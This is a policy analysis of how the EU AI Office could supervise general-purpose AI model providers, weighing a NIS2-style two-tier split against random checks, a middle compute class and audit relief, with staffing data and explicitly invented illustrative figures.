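Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channels the AI Office has opened for information that companies do not provide themselves. People who work with a provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A company that builds products on a model can complain under Article 89(2) that the provider has breached its duties. The general complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a member of the public cannot use it to report a suspicion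 that a laboratory hid an incident.

In November, three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their letter, which Uuk summarises, also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify the training compute and test results that providers declare. A provider that understates its compute can keep a model out of the stricter class. The AI Office would then have to find the error without the notification, risk assessment or incident reports required in that class.

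## Would the NIS2 split suit general-purpose AI models?

If the AI Office followed NIS2, it would check providers of systemic-risk models routinely and contact other providers only when it had some sign of a breach. The laboratory from the previous section could expect questions and tests in any year, while the start-up would hear from the Office only if a complaint, a news story or an alert from the scientific panel suggested a breach.

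The split would hardly change the laboratory's position, but the AI Office would lose its power under Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the start-up's documents without a sign of a breach. The Office could also adopt the split as a working rule by not requesting documents from ordinary providers it has no reason to suspect. It could later drop that rule, whereas an amendment to the Act would give small developers a guarantee.

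Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for firm enforcement, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers that develop the most capable models and should not wait for a major incident. Christoph asked whether the AI Office would use information requests routinely or save them for exceptional cases. He thought that early requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice would expose gaps before they became accepted practice. Neither mentions NIS2 in these remarks, so the comparison below is an inference from the two laws, with invented examples where figures are missing.

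### What the split would save

When a supervisor has few experts, that is one fairly strong argument for two tiers, because those experts are most useful where a failure would do the most harm. A week of an evaluator's time is better used on a model that can plan cyberattacks than on one that summarises meeting notes.

The split would also spare small developers some work. If the start-up has 25 staff and an information request occupies one of its engineers for a month, it loses a noticeable share of its engineering time, while the laboratory could pass the same request to a compliance department.

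But the AI Act already gives the start-up considerable relief, because ordinary models carry fewer duties, whereas NIS2 gives important entities relief only through lighter supervision. Protection from unprompted questions would be a second, smaller relief, since the AI Office has less to ask about.

### How many people the AI Office has

A Commission official told Soares that in July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety unit are close. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report that draws on Politico, gave 37. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply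 that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds.

The Office has grown quickly. Half a year before the model rules began to apply in August 2025, the European Business Review reported that the Office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. It compared this with more than 150 staff at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, which had no law to enforce.

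The EU may hire more staff, but perhaps not to supervise general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. According to Soares, the Commission has proposed these posts and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission told member states that it needed 53 full-time posts for a new task, supervising certain AI systems, such as chatbots whose makers also built the underlying model. It could fill 15 of the posts by moving existing staff, which leaves 38, the same number Fortune reported. If these are the same posts, the new recruits will mainly supervise finished products, and the 15 people who move may come from the teams that supervise models.

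Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the size of the current safety team, and slightly more than twice that of the safety and compliance teams combined.

Funding posts would not solve the problem alone. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that expertise in AI agents is especially scarce, and national authorities need it too. The Office can buy some outside help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*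 describes a EUR 9.08 million tender for contractors to help the Office monitor compliance and assess risks.

These shortages mean that the AI Office has to choose whom to examine closely, but they do not justify requiring evidence before it may look at anyone else. A supervisor that lacks the time for a check can decide not to make it, and a legal requirement for evidence would not increase its capacity.

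### Few providers, but a great deal of work on each

The European Commission expected NIS2 to cover about 110,000 organisations, too many for inspectors to visit every one. The AI Office sent its August requests to somewhat more than 30 companies. Even if several times as many provide general-purpose models in the EU, there would be few enough for the Office to know each one individually.

The workload argument, the main justification for the split in NIS2, is therefore much weaker for general-purpose AI models. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent, because under it the Commission supervises a small number of very large platforms. The platforms' duties took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph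 believes they made platforms take the law more seriously. He adds that the team handling the cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases.

The reply is that the number of companies is a poor measure of the work of supervision. An inspector can check a firewall in an afternoon, while testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon may take a group of specialists weeks, and they may have to repeat the test for the next version. Suppose the safety team has 38 people who each work 190 days a year, or 7,220 staff days. These figures and the others in the example are invented.

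| Task | Number a year | Staff days each | Total | Share of the team's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of a systemic-risk model | 20 | 240 | 4,800 | 66 per cent |
| Review of an ordinary provider's documents | 60 | 5 | 300 | 4 per cent |

On these assumptions, the team could not give every ordinary model a full evaluation, because 60 more evaluations would take twice the time it has. But it could easily read every ordinary provider's documents once a year. The reply justifies reserving evaluations for systemic-risk models, but it does little to justify a rule that forbids a five-day review.

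### Fewer signs of trouble from ordinary models

Unlike important entities under NIS2, providers of ordinary models do not have to submit incident reports that could lead to a case. If a customer's chatbot built on a start-up's model gave dangerous medical advice, the start-up could correct the model without telling the AI Office. If the AI Office waited for evidence before acting, it would therefore be relying on information that the Act does not require these providers to send.

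Evidence could still come from whistleblowers, complaints from companies that build on a model, and alerts from the scientific panel. The EU AI Act Newsletter notes that national market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI products, can also ask the Commission to act. The European Parliament (2026) describes the scientific panel as centralising expertise for both the AI Office and national authorities. But the panel's members need sources of information themselves, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) warned in August 2025 that the panel's work was subject to delay.

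Defenders of the split can answer that ordinary providers also have fewer rules to break, and that most breaches would be visible. Anyone can check whether the start-up has published its training summary. A company that builds a product on the model will notice if the instructions are missing. An incident report would be most useful for judging safety measures, which the start-up has no duty to take under the AI Act.

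That answer is right about most of the start-up's duties, but it fails for the number of operations used, which determines what those duties are. If the start-up reports 8 × 10^24 operations but used 1.2 × 10^25, its model belongs in the stricter class, and no customer could tell. An employee on the right team might know, but would have to be willing to report a current or former employer over a single figure.

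Lawmakers could close part of the gap by requiring every provider to report serious incidents, as NIS2 does for both its classes, but they should not expect too much from this. In the economic model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), the effect of a reporting duty depends on how much it covers, how well anyone can trace the cause of an incident, how promptly reports arrive, the regulator's capacity and the penalty for not reporting. Tracing the cause would be hard for the start-up, because it may not know who uses its model or for what. If it published the weights, it could not find out. Even for systemic-risk providers, the Commission learned of some of this year's incidents from the press.

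### Harm that nobody can undo

According to tportal, the European Commission has singled out four threats from the most advanced models: help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of the public. Some of the damage would be easier to repair than the rest. After a cyberattack, a company can restore encrypted files from a backup, but it cannot make stolen files secret again. A country might rerun a manipulated election, at great cost, but nobody could reverse an epidemic started by a biological attack.

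Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible in practice, whereas acting after the event makes most sense when the harm can be repaired. The Commission can order the start-up to recall its model, and the start-up can take the files off its website, but thousands of people may already have copies. A fine or a recall comes too late to prevent misuse of those copies.

However, ex post supervision can begin before any harm occurs. If a researcher showed that the start-up's hosted model gave workable instructions for attacking hospitals, the AI Office could act the same week. Irreversible harm is not unique to AI, as the death of the patient in Düsseldorf showed. And a provider's model is normally in the lighter class because it is not capable of the worst harms.

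The strength of this reply depends on whether the classes are right and whether a warning comes first. Touzet doubts that a warning will come first for some threats. She suggested starting enforcement with cyber risks but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control merely because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. A supervisor that needs evidence will tend to learn most about threats that cause small accidents before large ones, as attacks on computer networks do. A model that helps someone make a pathogen might cause no small accident first.

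Routine checks would not fully answer the objection. An annual evaluation in November cannot recall weights that a company published in March. If the harm is irreversible, the AI Office would need to examine the model before its release. It could use the early notifications it already receives to time its own tests, but that would depart further from NIS2 than any adjustment to the classes.

### A threshold that ages

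Compute is a useful measure of capability only while a given amount of it produces roughly the same capability. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one, so that the small model's own training needs little compute relative to what it can do.

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. The laboratory's model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Another company could match it with 1.8 × 10^25 a year later and with 9 × 10^24 after two years, which is below the threshold. The compute needed would fall below the threshold after about 22 months, or after about 15 if it halved every eight months. The laboratory's model would then remain in the stricter class, while a new model with the same capabilities would enter the lighter one.

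Open models speed this up because other companies can train the published weights further. Developers of open models are already near the top of the market. According to tportal, the AI Office's safety unit will watch models from companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that publish weights. As the techniques in such models spread, small providers can use them without repeating the research.

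A fixed threshold can also become too low. If chips get cheaper, many companies may use more than 10^25 operations to train models that are unremarkable by then, and the AI Office would have to spread its evaluators over all of them. Raising the threshold would reduce the Office's workload but widen the gap below the threshold. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government wanted the threshold updated by the time the provisions started to apply in August 2025.

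The Commission can respond by changing the threshold or designating individual models. A capability may also become less dangerous as it spreads. When most hospitals use the same tools to find flaws in their own systems, an attacker gains less from a model that can find those flaws. This argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where defenders can install a fix, and barely applies to biological weapons.

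However, the Commission can only designate a model that it knows to be unusually capable. Independent tests will reveal some of these models, at least when their developers publish them or let outsiders use them. To find the others, somebody has to examine models below the threshold without a reason to suspect the particular company, and a direct copy of NIS2 would rule that out.

### Four designs

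The following four designs all keep routine checks for systemic-risk models. Three of them differ in how they treat models below the threshold, while the other, audit relief, mainly changes the checks above it.

| Design | Systemic-risk models | Ordinary models | Would the AI Act have to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy of NIS2 | Routine checks | Checks only on evidence | Only to make the limit binding |
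| Copy plus random checks | Routine checks | Checks on evidence, and on a random sample each year | No |
| Middle class | Routine checks | Incident reports and compute declarations near the threshold, otherwise checks only on evidence | Yes |
| Audit relief | Fewer checks for certified providers | Checks only on evidence | Only to make the relief binding |

A direct copy of the NIS2 split is the easiest to explain and the most predictable for small companies. It is also weakest at detecting misclassified models, where the AI Act most needs strengthening, because the Office would find them only by chance.

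#### Random checks below the threshold

Under the second design, the AI Office would select some ordinary providers at random each year, ask for their documentation and training records, and check their declared compute against those materials. Article 91 already allows this. If the information were insufficient, the Office could then evaluate the model under Article 92.

Let t be the chance that a trigger leads the Office to examine a given non-compliant provider in a year, and r the chance that the random draw selects it. If the two are independent, the provider avoids both with probability (1 − r)(1 − t), so the chance of an examination is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − t). With the invented values r = 10 per cent and t = 5 per cent, that chance is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without random checks.

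| Chance of a trigger (t) | No random checks | r = 5 per cent | r = 10 per cent | r = 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 6.0 per cent | 10.9 per cent | 20.8 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 9.8 per cent | 14.5 per cent | 24.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 14.5 per cent | 19.0 per cent | 28.0 per cent |

Random checks make the most difference when triggers are rare. At t = 1 per cent, which may be more realistic for a company that quietly understates its compute, a 10 per cent draw raises the chance of an examination almost elevenfold. Over five years at the original values, a provider that stayed non-compliant would have about a 54 per cent chance of being examined, compared with 23 per cent if the Office waited for triggers.

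An examination may still miss the fault. If examiners found it 60 per cent of the time, the yearly chance of discovery would be 8.7 per cent with random checks and 3 per cent without them. A provider that falsified its training records would be harder to catch than one that had made a mistake, and examiners might also need the invoices for its computing time.

With 60 ordinary providers, a 10 per cent draw means six checks a year. Each would take 20 staff days, longer than a plain document review, because the examiners have to reconstruct the compute. The total of 120 days is under 2 per cent of the safety team's time in the invented programme, so the AI Office could carry out the checks even at its present size.

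The Office would learn little from six random checks in the first year. If a fifth of ordinary providers had misreported something important, it would still have about a 26 per cent chance of finding none of them. After 18 checks over three years, that chance would fall to about 2 per cent. The Office would then have a fair idea of whether it could trust the lighter class, which it could not get from any number of complaints.

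Small developers could object that an honest company would have a one in ten chance each year of losing several weeks to a check it did nothing to provoke. The Office could reduce the burden by keeping the first request short and leaving out companies it had recently cleared. It could also weight the draw towards models near the threshold or with many users. In Gujarat, inspectors found more extreme polluters when the regulator chose the plants than when plants were picked at random. Weighting would make the draw a less useful test of the whole class, so it seems sensible to aim most checks at likely problems and choose a few at random.

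#### A middle class near the threshold

At present, a provider normally has no duty to report incidents involving a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations, but normally has every duty in Article 55 for a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25, even though the two may be equally capable. A middle category could cover models trained with between, say, 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Their providers would declare their training compute each year and report serious incidents, but would not have to assess systemic risks.

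The start-up's model, at 1.8 × 10^24, would stay outside the middle class. If the start-up doubled the training data to 20 trillion tokens, the model would reach 3.6 × 10^24 and enter it. The AI Office would then learn of the model well before it approached the stricter class, and would receive incident reports that it does not otherwise get from the lighter class.

The drawback is that lawmakers would replace one arbitrary threshold with two, and both would become outdated. Some companies would stop training just short of the lower one. A distilled model might fall below both, however capable it was. The new class would also place duties on the medium-sized developers that the split was supposed to spare.

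Lawmakers could instead set the lower threshold at a fraction, such as a hundredth, of the largest training run that any provider had declared. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^24, and it would rise as the leading laboratories trained larger models. But a model that could help with a biological attack does not become safer because somebody else has built a stronger one. So although a relative threshold works for allocating evaluators, the AI Office would do better to use test results to decide which models are dangerous. That would again require it to examine models that nobody suspects.

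#### Audit relief for certified providers

The fourth design borrows from the Commission's proposal to exempt certified NIS2 entities from some audits. A laboratory that passed an independent assessment would face fewer tests by the AI Office. The Commission already offers a milder benefit by promising more trust to signatories of the Code.

In the invented programme, skipping the evaluations of half the 20 systemic-risk models would free 2,400 staff days a year, a third of the team's time. No other design would save nearly as much time, so relief would appeal to an Office that may never reach 160 people.

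But those would be the most valuable checks it makes, so the saving is worthwhile only if the certificate replaces them with something about as good. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cautions that extra documentation in a process the provider controls may not amount to independent verification. A certifier who only confirmed that the laboratory's own test reports were complete would learn very little about the model. One who ran new tests with full access would need the same rare specialists as the AI Office, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller than the Office's own staff.

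Certificates would also go out of date faster than in the water industry. A utility may run the same pump controls for ten years, but a laboratory may release several models in one year and change the safeguards on each after release. A certificate for a model released in January is therefore of little use in assessing one released in June.

Relief from supervision in advance would be safest for things that change slowly and ordinary auditors understand, such as locks on the server room, staff access rights and protection of the weights against theft. A laboratory with a good information security certificate could reasonably skip questions on those subjects until it had a serious incident. The AI Office should keep the tests of dangerous capabilities for itself, at least while so few outsiders can do them.
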